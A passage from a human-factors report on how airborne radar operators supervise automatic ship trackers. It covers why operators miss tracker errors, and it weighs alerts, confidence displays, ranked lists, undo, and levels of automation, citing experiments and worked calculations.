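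McFadden's later overview of the research programme describes further experiments with automatic detection, but doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects. One experiment varied the detection threshold and the tracker's reliability. Performance was slightly but significantly better when a low threshold, which let in some noise, was combined with a moderately reliable tracker. With this combination, people also spent longer working in each update, and they corrected more of the tracker's errors because its tracking was less consistent.

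When participants could choose the settings themselves, most raised the detection threshold to keep false tracks off the display and made the tracker maintain its tracks as consistently as possible. They then searched for vessels with weak returns by hand. These choices made the work easier but also removed the interruptions that might have led participants to look at a misassociated track.

### Does practice by hand help?

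In 1998, McFadden and colleagues proposed that practice at manual tracking might help people notice the tracker's errors. McFadden, Vimalachandran and Blackmore continued the programme in 2004 with *Factors affecting performance on target monitoring task employing an automatic tracker*, which examined whether people use a tracker in the same way as better-studied kinds of automation, such as aircraft autopilots and process controllers.

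McFadden's overview describes a training experiment from the programme without naming the paper that reports it. One group learned the task by hand before receiving the tracker, and another had the tracker from the start. The group that started with the tracker did better at first because it missed fewer vessels. The tracker handled routine updates, which gave this group time to work out how to find weak vessels. The other group developed the same methods once it had the tracker, and the groups showed no consistent difference over the long term.

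This result conflicts with research on other automation, in which people with substantial manual experience detected more of its errors than people who had trained only on the automated system. The Toronto task may have been simple enough to learn with or without manual practice. Real radar work takes much longer to learn, so the result is weak evidence against manual practice for radar operators.

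### Why errors last longer with a better tracker

In the 1998 paper, McFadden attributed the missed errors to inadequate monitoring of a tracker that people saw as reliable. In the later overview, she wrote that there was little evidence of complacency and attributed the missed errors mainly to their low visibility.

The way the tracker works, rather than the participants' psychology, explains part of the increase in misassociations. The wider gates that made the tracker more reliable also made swaps more likely. Once a swap has happened, a reliable tracker preserves it, whereas an unreliable one soon loses one of the two tracks, which puts an X on the display and gives the participant a reason to look.

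A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If a track that follows the wrong vessel counts as held, the worst and best working versions in the first experiment held 55% and 85% of their tracks on each update. Suppose the tracker loses each track independently of the others:

| | 55% held | 85% held |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of holding both swapped tracks on one update | 0.55² = 30% | 0.85² = 72% |
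| Average number of updates before it loses one of them | 1 / (1 − 0.30) = 1.4 | 1 / (1 − 0.72) = 3.6 |

Participants could therefore monitor both versions equally well and still leave swaps in place more than twice as long with the better one. In the actual experiment the tracker tended to lose the same vessels repeatedly, so these figures are only a guide. Even so, a rise in uncorrected errors does not prove that people had become less watchful.

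### Four explanations of missed errors

In 1998, McFadden and colleagues favoured complacency as the explanation. A complacent operator has the time and information to check the tracker but checks too little because it usually works. According to McFadden's overview, complacency usually appears when people have several tasks at once, and it tends to grow over repeated sessions. The heavy users in the first experiment partly fit this description, since they left the tracker's errors uncorrected even though they had time to spare.

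The vigilance decrement is a fall in performance during a watch. Grier et al. (2003) point to evidence that it results from depleted mental resources, not low arousal. Watching for rare events imposes a high workload and can be very stressful, so an operator who looks idle may be tiring. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025), participants took a demanding attention test for about 12 minutes, then repeated it while also doing a driving-based tracking task. Some measures of performance changed within those 12 minutes, and the pattern depended on how fast the targets came. A 20-minute run in Toronto was therefore long enough for such changes. The 1998 paper shows how use of the tracker changed during a run, but not whether participants caught fewer errors towards the end.

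A person may also miss errors while dividing attention sensibly. The Toronto participants knew how many vessels to find, so they could tell from the count when a track was missing, but a swap didn't change the count. McFadden reports that they were worst at noticing the tracker's errors while searching for new vessels, and suggests that they used their free time to look for missing vessels instead of wrong tracks. People do shift their attention in response to an aid's errors. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, participants did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automatic diagnostic aid. When the aid missed more problems, they paid more attention to the raw data and did worse at the tracking task.

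Finally, the error may be hard to see even for someone looking at it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish between automation that gives wrong advice and automation that gives none. In the Toronto task, the X clearly marked a lost track, which was missing advice, but only a kink in the trail distinguished a misassociated track, which was wrong advice, from any other track.

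People can miss things much more obvious than a kink. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) reviews cases in which people fail to notice a clearly visible item, from typing errors to cyclists at a junction. It argues that mental processes that usually work well make some of these errors inevitable. A related failure, inattentional blindness, occurs when someone misses an unexpected event because their attention is elsewhere. *Transient Signals and Inattentional Blindness in a Multi-object Tracking Task* (Palmer, Yamani and colleagues, 2018) examines this failure in people following several moving objects. An operator is in a similar situation when watching a group of tracks while two others swap.

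The low visibility of some errors, combined with a preference for searching, fits most of the Toronto results. It explains why participants repaired lost tracks but left swaps alone, and why they did worst while searching. It explains the gap between heavy and light users less well, since both had the same display. Complacency could explain that gap, but so could the light users' greater skill, and four people in each group are too few to tell which.

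### Tired operators and false cues

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested trained military operators under harder conditions. Their job is to find threats on the seabed. They searched sonar images for three types of object, one of which was the main target in each session. Software drew a dashed circle around anything that resembled the main target, and the operator had to accept or reject each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its error rates are secret, but the researchers matched them to those of systems in service.

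The 36 operators stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions, starting at 07:00, 18:00, 00:30 and 07:00 the next morning. Each person worked without cues in one of the two daytime sessions and with cues in the other three.

| | Daytime, no cues | Daytime, with cues | 00:30, with cues | Next morning, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
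| False cues accepted | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | – | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Time taken | 89 minutes | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Trust in the cues, from 1 to 7 | – | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The cues did not help rested operators find more targets. The results were about 5.5 times as probable if cues made no difference as if they did. The experiment could not show whether cues helped tired operators keep up their performance, because everyone had cues at night. In an earlier study by the same group, operators kept up their performance through a similar night without cues, and Smith and colleagues think experience is the more likely reason that performance held up in both studies.

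The false cues matter most for tracker supervision. The operators had to make an explicit decision about every circle they saw, so they could not have missed a false cue by never checking it. They still accepted between a fifth and just over a quarter of the false ones. An operator who inspects every doubtful track could likewise approve some false ones. In a US Air Force study of airborne radar images, *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), people did worse with cues that were all false than with no cues.

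Fatigue had a clearer effect on how well the operators judged their own decisions. They rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5. Their average confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6, while their confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 in the daytime to 2.5 the next morning. The chance that a randomly chosen correct detection had a higher rating than a randomly chosen false alarm, counting ties as half, fell from 75% in the daytime session with cues to 70% by the next morning. The change is small, but the navy uses confidence ratings to help decide where to send equipment to investigate. On a patrol aircraft, a tired operator at the end of a shift might also pass on a doubtful identity with too much confidence.

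Trust fell over the night, but operators accepted and rejected cues at about the same rates as before. The Toronto participants also changed their use of the tracker very little when its reliability fell. Operators' reported trust in a tracker may therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Repeated experience of the cues, as well as fatigue, may have lowered trust, since the sessions with tired operators always came last.

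The hit rate did not fall either, which shows that experienced operators can keep up a search through a night without sleep. But these are averages over sessions of more than an hour, so they could hide a decline within each session. The operators also set their own pace through the images. An airborne operator has to notice a swap while the vessels keep moving, with no circle on the screen to prompt a decision.

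### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the explanations by inserting swaps into a simulated radar picture at chosen times and recording where the operator looks. The swaps would have to be the same for every version of the tracker and last until the operator corrected them. The tracker's reliability would then not affect the number or lifetime of swaps, although it did in Toronto.

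| Explanation | Expected behaviour | Change that should improve detection |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The operator seldom checks, even with time to spare and a known error rate | Experiencing several tracker errors |
| Vigilance decrement | Detection falls during the watch while the workload stays the same | A rest |
| Sensible allocation | The operator checks as often as the error rate and other tasks justify | Less other work, or a greater reward for finding swaps |
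| Low visibility | The operator looks at the swapped tracks but does not react | A plainer sign of the swap |

Eye tracking would give the clearest evidence of whether swaps are hard to see. If operators looked at most swapped tracks and still missed the swaps, asking them to check more often would help little. A plainer sign might help even operators who never looked, by attracting their attention, so testing an improved display alone would not show whether the swaps had been hard to see. A vigilance decrement can affect both what people notice and where they look, so researchers would need to compare early and late swaps on otherwise identical displays.

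Complacency and sensible allocation are the hardest to tell apart, because both lead an operator to leave tracks unchecked. The difference depends on what checking them would have achieved. Suppose the operator can check 100 tracks in ten minutes, as in the earlier example, and one track in 200 is wrong. If checking a wrong track always reveals the error, the operator will find one error every twenty minutes on average. If the operator could instead find one new boat every ten minutes by searching, and a new boat is worth as much as a corrected error, the operator should search.

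Now suppose that one track in 25 is wrong. Ten minutes of checking would find four errors, so an operator who knew this should switch to checking and would be complacent to carry on searching. The experimenters would have to tell participants the error rate or give them enough practice to learn it, since otherwise they might not know that the tracker had become worse.

They would also need to measure each person's manual skill first, then randomly assign people to use the tracker heavily or lightly. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues have taken a similar first step with simulated maritime threat assessment, measuring 35 people's performance before introducing an AI aid that learns experts' strategies and estimates its own reliability. In the Toronto experiment, random assignment would have shown whether heavy use of the tracker caused people to miss its errors or people who were already likely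 to miss them chose to use it more.

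## Which aids help operators find and correct tracker errors?

An operator can miss a swap because nothing prompts them to check the track, or because they check it and see nothing wrong. An alert can help with the first problem. The second requires better evidence on the screen, such as the plots behind a track. Other aids help the operator correct an error faster once they have found it. The aids in this table give the operator information or suggestions, and the operator decides what to do.

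| Aid | Supervisory task | Tracker failures it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Trails and uncertainty displays | Check associations, start missed tracks | Swaps, coasting tracks, vessels with no track |
| Alerts and confidence displays | Check associations and identities | Swaps, wrong AIS identities, lost tracks |
| Ranked list of tracks | Choose what to check first | Any error on an existing track |
| Record of recent changes | Catch up after an interruption | Lost and broken tracks, swaps |
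| Suggested repairs | Repair swaps and duplicates | Swaps, duplicates, broken tracks |
| One-step correction and undo | Carry out a repair or reverse it | Any of these, and the operator's own mistakes |

Experiments on these aids have mostly used students or novices in simulations of ships, submarines, drones and power stations, so their results apply only indirectly to airborne radar operators.

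### Trails and uncertainty displays

A track's trail is more useful if the display also shows the plots, because the operator can then compare the track with the radar detections it was built from. In the earlier swap between the fishing boat and the second boat, the trails of the two tracks cross smoothly. The display of plots, however, shows two plots, then one merged plot for two scans, then two plots again. The boats could have either crossed or turned away from each other, so the operator has a reason to doubt the label.

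Keeping plots on the screen for several minutes might also reveal a boat that has no track. Bung Tidblom and Jansson sketched such a display for Saab's airborne early-warning aircraft, inspired by old long-exposure photographs of radar screens, but the operators who saw the sketch did not understand it well enough to judge it. Whether a faint boat would stand out depends on the clutter. In ten minutes, a boat making eight knots with a detection probability of 0.2 leaves about 12 plots along a line 2.5 kilometres long. In the rough water of the earlier examples, a strip 320 metres wide around that line would collect about 24 false plots in the same time, and the boat would be hard to pick out. With a tenth of the clutter, there would be two or three false plots, and the line should be obvious.

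An uncertainty display draws a region around each track's predicted position to show where the vessel could be. It is most useful for coasting tracks. After two minutes without a plot, the fishing boat could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of about 1.3 kilometres, and a crew that sees the circle will not expect to find the boat at its centre. But the region is only right if the tracker has associated the plots correctly. After a swap, the labelled track has a small circle around the wrong boat, which could make the operator more confident in a false identity. A hundred circles would also hide the vessels beneath them, so a designer might draw circles only for coasting tracks and the track the operator has selected.

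In *Interface Design for Sonobuoy Systems*, Chen (2007) built a display for maritime patrol aircraft, which this report covers, but for a different sensor, the sonobuoy. Crews drop these floating listening devices to find submarines. On the map, a line showed each buoy's drift, and a buoy's icon turned red when it detected something. Yellow areas showed where the submarine might be and were more solid where two buoys' areas overlapped.

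Three people who played anti-submarine computer games tried the prototype. All three quickly noticed when buoys turned red, and pointed to the overlap when asked where the submarine was. They were worse at noticing faults. One never noticed a buoy with a flat battery, and another never noticed a faulty buoy, where the only visible sign of the fault was a missing drift line. With three participants and no other display for comparison, the test cannot show that the design improves performance. It does suggest that people notice an added colour more readily than a missing line, so a coasting track on a radar display should gain a mark, such as a dashed outline, when its plots stop.

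### How many alerts are real?

An alert marks a track when some measurable sign suggests an error. Two tracks may have competed for one plot, a vessel's length in the radar image may have changed, or a track may have moved away from its AIS report. Suppose there are 200 tracks, four of them wrong, and the aid marks 90% of the wrong tracks and 5% of the correct ones:

- Real alerts: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6
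- False alerts: 196 × 0.05 = 9.8
- Share of alerts that are real: 3.6 / 13.4 = 27%

Nearly three out of four flagged tracks are false alerts, because correct tracks outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1. Even so, a flagged track is about 13 times as likely to be wrong as a track chosen at random. If each check takes six seconds, the operator can check all the flagged tracks in 80 seconds, while checking all 200 tracks would take 20 minutes. If each check needs three minutes with the camera, checking the flagged tracks takes 40 minutes.

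People who receive mostly false alerts tend to respond more slowly or ignore some of them, which human-factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect. A busy operator may be right to ignore an alert that has a 27% chance of being real and takes three minutes to check. But some real errors then stay on the screen even though the aid flagged them.

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and correct a track that was right. Suppose a radar operator accepts 27% of the false alerts and rejects 22% of the real ones, the same rates as for the rested sonar operators described earlier. The result would be:

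- Wrong tracks repaired: 3.6 × 0.78 = 2.8
- Correct tracks spoiled: 9.8 × 0.27 = 2.6

All this work would reduce the number of wrong tracks only from 4 to 3.8. A boat seen through a camera is probably easier to judge than an object in a sonar image of the seabed, so a radar operator with a camera should do better than the sonar figures. But an operator who has only a smooth trail and a good quality score to go on may do worse.

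A designer can raise the share of alerts that are real in two ways, but both leave more errors unmarked. The third row of this table assumes that 20 tracks have recently passed close to another vessel and that two of them have been swapped with each other.

| Alert rule | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Wrong tracks left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks, 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% | 0.4 |
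| All tracks, 70% detection, 1% false alarms | 2.8 | 2.0 | 59% | 1.2 |
| Only tracks after a close pass, 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 1.8 | 0.9 | 67% | 2.2 |

The false-alarm rate also needs a stated time period. If the aid tested every correct track independently on each ten-second scan, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 95% of the correct tracks would trigger a false alarm within ten minutes. An alert triggered by an event, such as a close pass, avoids this.

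The form of the alert also matters. Chen ruled out audible alerts because patrol aircraft are noisy and sonar operators wear headphones to listen to the buoys. Blinking symbols might disrupt the operator's work or hold attention too long. Chen proposed a band of colour that would lead the eye from the window the operator is using to the new information, but did not build it into the prototype.

Bung Tidblom and Jansson designed an alert for vessels and aircraft that behave abnormally. It shows a reason and a suggested identity, and the operator can agree, disagree or postpone. A postponed alert disappears for a couple of minutes and returns if the track still looks abnormal. The operators thought such a tool could be useful but found it unclear what would count as abnormal. Postponement would work badly for swaps, because a swapped track looks normal within a few scans and the alert would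 not return. An alert raised after two vessels pass close together has to stay until someone settles which is which. It should also cover vessels that are already identified, since Bung Tidblom and Jansson found that operators pay less attention to a track once they have identified it.

### Displays of the tracker's confidence

A confidence display shows operators how far they can currently rely on the automation. *Human-automation collaborative tracker of fused object* (Stanard, Aspiras and colleagues, 2022), a US Air Force patent, describes one for software that follows a vehicle in video from a remotely piloted aircraft. With existing software, the box around the vehicle simply vanishes when tracking fails. Crews take lost tracks seriously, and one operations centre had a sign counting the days since the last one.

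The software compares points on the vehicle in successive images and bases its confidence on how many match. The display shows current confidence as a colour or number, along with past or projected values. When confidence falls too low, the software warns the operator and lists likely causes, such as a change of light or a tree blocking the view. Over time, this could teach operators which conditions make the tracker fail. Stanard and colleagues had built only part of the design into a software prototype, and a patent is not evidence that operators perform better with the design.

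An aviation experiment gives better evidence. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and recommended a response. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a first response that did not work.

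These were experienced pilots doing a realistic task, which makes the result stronger than most in this field. However, a radar operator who accepts a swapped label may see no sign of the mistake for the rest of the flight, while a pilot who chooses the wrong response to ice soon feels the aircraft behave badly.

The confidence value also has to fall when the error happens. In the earlier swap, both tracks' quality scores kept rising, so a display of track quality would have reassured the operator just as the error occurred. The operator needs a separate estimate of the chance that the label is still on the right vessel.

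### A close pass with an aid

The tracker can calculate such an estimate from information it already has. In the swap described earlier, an aid could work as follows:

1. On scan 2, the radar merges the boats' echoes into one plot. The aid marks both tracks and adds a question mark to the fishing boat's label.
2. On scan 4, two plots appear again. The aid calculates how well they fit each of the two possible pairings.
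3. It draws both pairings on the map with their probabilities, and prompts the operator to look at the boats with the camera before trusting either identity.

On scan 4, the pairing in which the boats crossed scores 1.6 points higher than the pairing in which they turned away. The scores are logarithms, so this difference makes crossing about five times (e^1.6) as probable. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the aid displays 83% for crossing and 17% for turning away.

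The boats turned away, so the less probable pairing is correct. Without the aid, the operator would have seen only the more probable one. The percentages depend on the tracker's assumption that vessels usually hold their course. Boats about to collide often turn, and an operator who knows this could reasonably treat the two pairings as closer in probability than 83% to 17%.

Suppose that a camera look identifies a boat correctly 95% of the time. The operator first points the camera at the boat under the fishing boat's label and sees no nets. The probability that the boats turned away rises to:

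- (0.17 × 0.95) / (0.17 × 0.95 + 0.83 × 0.05) = 80%

The operator then looks at the other boat and sees nets. If mistakes in the two looks are unrelated, the probability reaches 99%, and the operator moves the label. The aid should prompt the operator to look at both boats, because one look would have left a one-in-five chance of error.

Haze or other work may keep the operator from checking the tracks with the camera. The aid can then keep the label on both tracks and show that it belongs to only one of them. If the crew has to report before anyone has checked, it gives the patrol vessel both positions. The patrol vessel may have to inspect two boats, but it will not miss the fishing boat by intercepting the wrong one.

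The main new risk is that the operator accepts the more probable answer without checking it with the camera. If the probabilities are accurate, an operator who always does this when the larger one is 83% will be wrong after 17 of every 100 such passes. The aid could also ask for too many checks. With 30 close passes an hour and three minutes for the two looks after each pass, the checks would take 90 minutes of camera time every hour. The aid should therefore prompt the operator only when a pass involves an identified vessel or one that matters to the flight, because a swap between two unidentified boats of no interest makes only their track histories wrong.

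### Which track should the operator check first?

A ranked list puts doubtful tracks in the order in which the operator should check them. The simplest order is by the chance that each track is wrong, but that can waste time, because some errors correct themselves and some checks are slow. A better measure is how much wrong tracking a check is likely to prevent for each minute it takes:

- value of a check = chance of an error × time the error would last / time needed to check

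The figures here are invented, except for the 17% from the close pass and the 80-second life of a false track. They are based on two hours of the flight remaining.

| Track | Chance of an error | Time the error would last | Time to check | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false track among waves | 60% | 80 seconds | 10 seconds | 4.8 |
| Labelled boat after a close pass | 17% | 2 hours | 3 minutes | 6.8 |
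| Named cargo ship slightly off its AIS position | 10% | 2 hours | 30 seconds | 24 |

Ranking by the chance of an error alone would reverse the order and put 20 wave tracks ahead of the fishing boat. The formula assumes that every check determines whether there is an error and that all errors are equally serious. A designer could multiply each value by a measure of importance, so that a suspected smuggler would rank above a ferry.

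The ranking also helps when most alerts are false, as in the earlier calculation. If the operator has time to check five of the 13 or so alerts and picks them at random, about 1.3 will be real. If 60% of the five top-ranked alerts are real, the operator will find three errors in the same time.

*Human-Machine Interfaces for Future Submarine Control Rooms* (Fay, 2023) suggests a similar aid for submarines, a display that recommends which contact to work on next, but does not test the idea on its own. The closest experiment concerns when to stop looking at one image and move to the next.

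Deza, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of 18 people as they searched simulated aerial video for a person and decided whether the person was armed. The researchers had already measured how accuracy rises with search time, the number of eye movements, and how well those movements cover the image. When all three measures indicated that more searching would gain little, a red sign telling people to keep searching turned green. If someone pressed a key to move on before then, the aid briefly showed a map of cluttered areas they had not yet examined.

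The average search time fell from 2.88 to 1.94 seconds, and accuracy did not change significantly. The reduction may be smaller, since the paper's statistical test gives an average of only 0.31 seconds. The number of images each person completed rose by about 7%, from 54 to 58.

A similar aid could tell a radar operator when a routine look at a track has gone on long enough, or which part of the screen nobody has examined recently. It would need an eye tracker at the console and new measurements for every type of error. Half of the images in the experiment contained a person, while only one track in 50 is wrong in the alert example. The images also contained all the evidence from the start. An operator who looks at a swapped track for longer may learn nothing more, because the evidence is in the plots from several minutes ago or in a camera view that nobody has yet taken.

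A list of suspect tracks can also narrow the search too much. Deza and colleagues warn that when a computer marks possible targets, people may stop searching early and miss the targets it has not marked. A ranked list of tracks cannot include a vessel that has no track, so an operator who works down the list may correct swaps well and still miss the small boat the patrol was sent to find. Adding periodic prompts to the list to search part of the sea would partly compensate.

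### What changed while the operator looked away?

Radio calls, camera work and shift changes take the operator away from the radar picture. A record of changes lists what happened in the meantime. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) tested this kind of aid in a ship-control simulation.

The 22 participants, all students, supervised a system that holds a ship in position with its thrusters. They monitored nine values, such as wind strength and thruster power. In half of the runs, they turned away for about two minutes to do a different task. A loud alarm then sounded, and they had to choose one of six responses, from doing nothing to detaching the ship. In half of the runs, an arrow appeared beside any value that had changed substantially and stayed until the end.

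| | Correct responses | Time for a correct response | Mental effort, from 0 to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 seconds | 50 |
| No interruption, with arrows | 70% | – | 53 |
| Interruption, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 seconds | 79 |
| Interruption, with arrows | 78% | 23.9 seconds | 67 |

After an interruption, the arrows raised accuracy from 58% to 78%, close to the 80% achieved without arrows by people who had watched throughout. Each condition included 66 decisions, three per person, so the gain amounts to about 13 more correct decisions. The arrows did not help people who had watched throughout. Their accuracy was lower with arrows, at 70%, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the abstract, the arrows increased workload in those runs, but the difference was only three points, and the results section includes no direct test of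 it.

Interrupted participants remained slow even with the arrows. Van der Kleij and colleagues explain this with a two-stage theory of recovery, in which people must first remember what they were doing and then find out what has changed. The arrows helped only with the second stage. A radar console could help with the first by highlighting the checks still to be done and the track the operator was examining before the interruption.

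The principle should carry over to radar, but the same design will not work, because every moving track changes on every scan, whereas nine numbers need at most nine arrows. Even a list of only the tracks that had appeared or disappeared would be far too long. The rough patch in the earlier example holds about 20 false tracks at a time, each lasting 80 seconds, so about 150 appear and 150 disappear in ten minutes. The record would have to summarise these in one entry and list important events separately, such as the loss of a named vessel's track, a close pass, or a new track starting where an old one ended. If the software omits an important event, the operator may assume that nothing happened.

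Bung Tidblom and Jansson's timeline is closer to the airborne task. It lets the operator replay the mission at any speed and marks important events with symbols. The early-warning operators who reviewed it all agreed that replaying past events would be useful. They criticized a second function, which predicted future movements, because a prediction that nothing unusual will happen could create a false sense of security. Bung Tidblom and Jansson also point out that an operator who spends too long replaying past events loses track of the present. The review collected opinions and did not measure performance.

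At 20 times normal speed, an operator can watch ten minutes of radar history in 30 seconds. To reveal swaps, the replay has to include the plots, because a replay of tracks alone would repeat the tracker's mistake and show two boats crossing smoothly. At a change of shift, the incoming operator could use the same replay to see which identities are based on a camera look and which boats have since passed close to another.

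### Suggested repairs and the evidence for them

An aid can also suggest a correction, such as exchanging two labels, merging duplicate tracks, or joining a new track to one that ended nearby. Showing the evidence for a suggestion, which researchers call transparency, gives the operator a chance to recognise a bad one.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. In most, people who could see more of the automation's reasoning understood the situation better or performed better, and only two found a higher workload. The results most relevant to suggested repairs come from experiments in which people judged the automation's proposals. In several of these, people who saw more of the reasoning were better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones.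 In one they took longer to respond.

Results conflict even within a single project. In two experiments with licensed nuclear operators, designers put information about the automation next to the equipment it controlled or had the system announce what it was doing. Workload fell, and operators responded faster to faults. In a third experiment, separate displays showed the activity of automation that ran the whole plant. These displays gave no clear benefit, and operators detected fewer abnormal readings. The location of the information may explain the difference, but the type of automation also changed, and the experiments did not test the two separately.

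Differences in measurement explain other conflicts. One study in the review found that transparency improved awareness when researchers tested people's knowledge of the situation, but not when people rated their own awareness. van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that these ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. The ship-control experiment with the arrows used the same self-rating method, so its accuracy figures are better evidence than its awareness scores. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review tested people without expertise in the task, and some had as few as ten participants.

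When the tracker may have swapped two boats, the aid should show the evidence beside them on the map. It could draw the plots from the close pass under each possible pairing, and place the stored camera image of the fishing boat next to the new image. The Toronto experiments suggest avoiding a feedback window like theirs, which was separate from the main display and combined the scores of all the tracks.

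Evidence can also lead an operator to accept a bad suggestion. If the aid proposes merging two tracks because they move together, the operator may agree and remove a tug or its tow from the picture. The aid should therefore show that possibility and prompt for a radar image. *Results of an Investigation of Concepts for Developing Computer-Based Decision Support* (Chalmers, 1998), a Canadian report on frigates, argues that a support system must leave operators free to reason and improvise. In this case, the operator should be able to accept the merger, reject it or leave the question open.

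The largest measured gains in this kind of work come from Fay's experiment with submarine displays. The 45 participants, mostly novices, used sonar to build a picture of surrounding vessels. They worked with a copy of a contemporary system, which has separate screens for sonar and for plotting positions, and a new display that put everything on one map.

| | Contemporary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
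| Sonar traces that participants told the system to follow | 65% | 91% |
| Vessels for which they merged tracks | 17% | 74% |
| Merges that were correct | 25% | 89% |
| Typical error of the best position estimate | 573 metres | 70 metres |

Merging sonar tracks is similar to removing duplicate radar tracks, so the improvement looks promising. But the experiment cannot show what caused it, because the displays differed in more than one way. The new display found traces automatically and showed data from all the submarine's sonar arrays at once, while participants had to switch between arrays on the old one. Many people may have merged nothing with the old display, which could have lowered the old display's figure for correct merges. The results for position error come from only 16 people. The thesis's abstract lists lower workload among the benefits, but the display had no statistically significant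 effect on workload.

Fay also proposed that the system recommend merges and warn the operator when a merge looks wrong. These suggestions came from an earlier analysis of the operators' work, and the experiment did not test them separately. Fay prefers automation that does a small job when the operator requests it, because the operator is then paying attention to the result and is more likely to notice a failure.

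### One-step correction and undo

A slow correction procedure discourages operators from making small repairs. The three-step repair in the Toronto task was one example. Fay describes another on the submarine display, where operators could picture a vessel's path but had to drag both ends of a line into place to enter it.

One command can correct a swap by exchanging the two labels, the camera images and the parts of the trails from before the close pass. The software does not have to recalculate the boats' positions, because each track is already following a real boat. A mistaken merger is harder to reverse, because the software must go back to the moment of the merger and repeat the updates up to the present. It can do this only if it has kept the plots of the track it removed.

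Keeping that history takes little memory. Each track needs four numbers per scan for position and speed along two axes, and ten more for the table of their uncertainties. For 200 tracks and 360 scans an hour, that is about a million numbers an hour, or eight megabytes at eight bytes each. The plots need some additional space.

Undo makes it safer to act on a suggestion, but it may also lead operators to accept suggestions with less thought. It helps only if the operator later notices the mistake, and a wrongly exchanged pair of labels looks as normal as a correct one. A preview might help operators catch some of these errors earlier. Stanard and colleagues' video display lets the operator watch what the automatic tracker would follow before handing over to it. A radar console could similarly show the two corrected trails before the operator confirms the exchange.

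An undo command cannot reverse every consequence of a tracker error. If the crew has already reported the fishing boat's position by radio, the patrol vessel will keep heading for the wrong boat until someone radios a correction. The console can help by listing everyone who received the old identity. Colleagues on the aircraft may also remember the boat by its track number, as the crew of the Vincennes may have remembered the airliner. If the operator swaps the labels but not the track numbers, a colleague who has been watching track 27 is now watching a different boat. A note beside both tracks showing when the operator swapped their labels would warn anyone who still goes by the number.

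## When should an aid act without asking the operator?

A tracker with 200 tracks and a ten-second scan can make 1,200 associations a minute without the operator's approval. The aids described so far instead give the operator evidence or a suggestion and then wait. Waiting is safe while the operator has time to answer, but a busy operator may leave a good suggestion unread for several minutes. A designer therefore has to decide which corrections an aid may make alone, and whether that permission should change during the flight.

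### From suggestion to independent action

Thomas Sheridan, who introduced the term supervisory control, set out ten levels of automation. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence, reproduce his scale, which runs from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the operator. The levels in between matter most for tracker supervision. Suppose an aid suspects that two tracks follow one vessel:

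| Degree | What happens to the two tracks |
|---|---|
| Suggest | The aid points out the likely duplicate, and the operator merges the tracks by hand |
| Act on approval | The aid merges them once the operator agrees |
| Act unless the operator objects | The aid announces the merger and carries it out after a set time |
| Act and report | The aid merges them at once and displays a notice |
| Act and report on request | The aid merges them at once, and the operator finds out only by looking it up |

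Sheridan also distinguished sharing control from trading it. In shared control, the person and the computer handle different parts of the job at the same time, as when a tracker updates positions while the operator identifies vessels. In traded control, one hands the whole job to the other, and it is hard to know when to hand it over and when to take it back.

A naval system from the Netherlands can divide the work more finely. de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe four levels, which a ship's crew can apply to each task and each track separately:

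- **Advice:** the computer's opinion appears when the operator presses a key.
- **Consent:** the computer also warns the operator when their opinions differ.
- **Veto:** the computer acts and notifies the operator, who can intervene.
- **System:** the computer takes over the task completely.

At every level, the computer identifies each track itself and stores its identification separately from the operator's. On a patrol aircraft, a similar arrangement could leave ferries to the computer and unidentified boats to the operator. It would also preserve the operator's judgement when the computer disagreed.

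### When does acting do less harm than asking?

The answer depends on how likely the correction is to be right, how long a wrong correction would last, and what waiting costs. Suppose a correction has a probability p of being right. While the aid waits w minutes for an answer, any existing error remains. If the aid acts wrongly, the new error lasts u minutes, until someone reverses it. Let c be the harm done by a minute of waiting compared with a minute of wrong correction. Acting does less harm on average when (1 − p) × u is less than p × c × w, which means:

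- p > u / (u + c × w)

If the operator takes five minutes to answer, the aid needs the following confidence before it acts alone:

| Situation | u | c | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone would soon notice a wrong correction | 1 minute | 1 | 17% |
| A wrong correction would last for the rest of the flight | 120 minutes | 1 | 96% |
| The same, but waiting does ten times as much harm per minute | 120 minutes | 10 | 71% |

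After one camera look in the earlier close pass, the probability that the boats had turned away from each other was 80%. An aid that exchanged the labels at that point would be acting too early, because a wrong exchange could last for hours. The calculation is biased towards asking, because it assumes that the operator always answers correctly and that answering takes no time away from other work.

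### Starting, merging, deleting and identifying tracks

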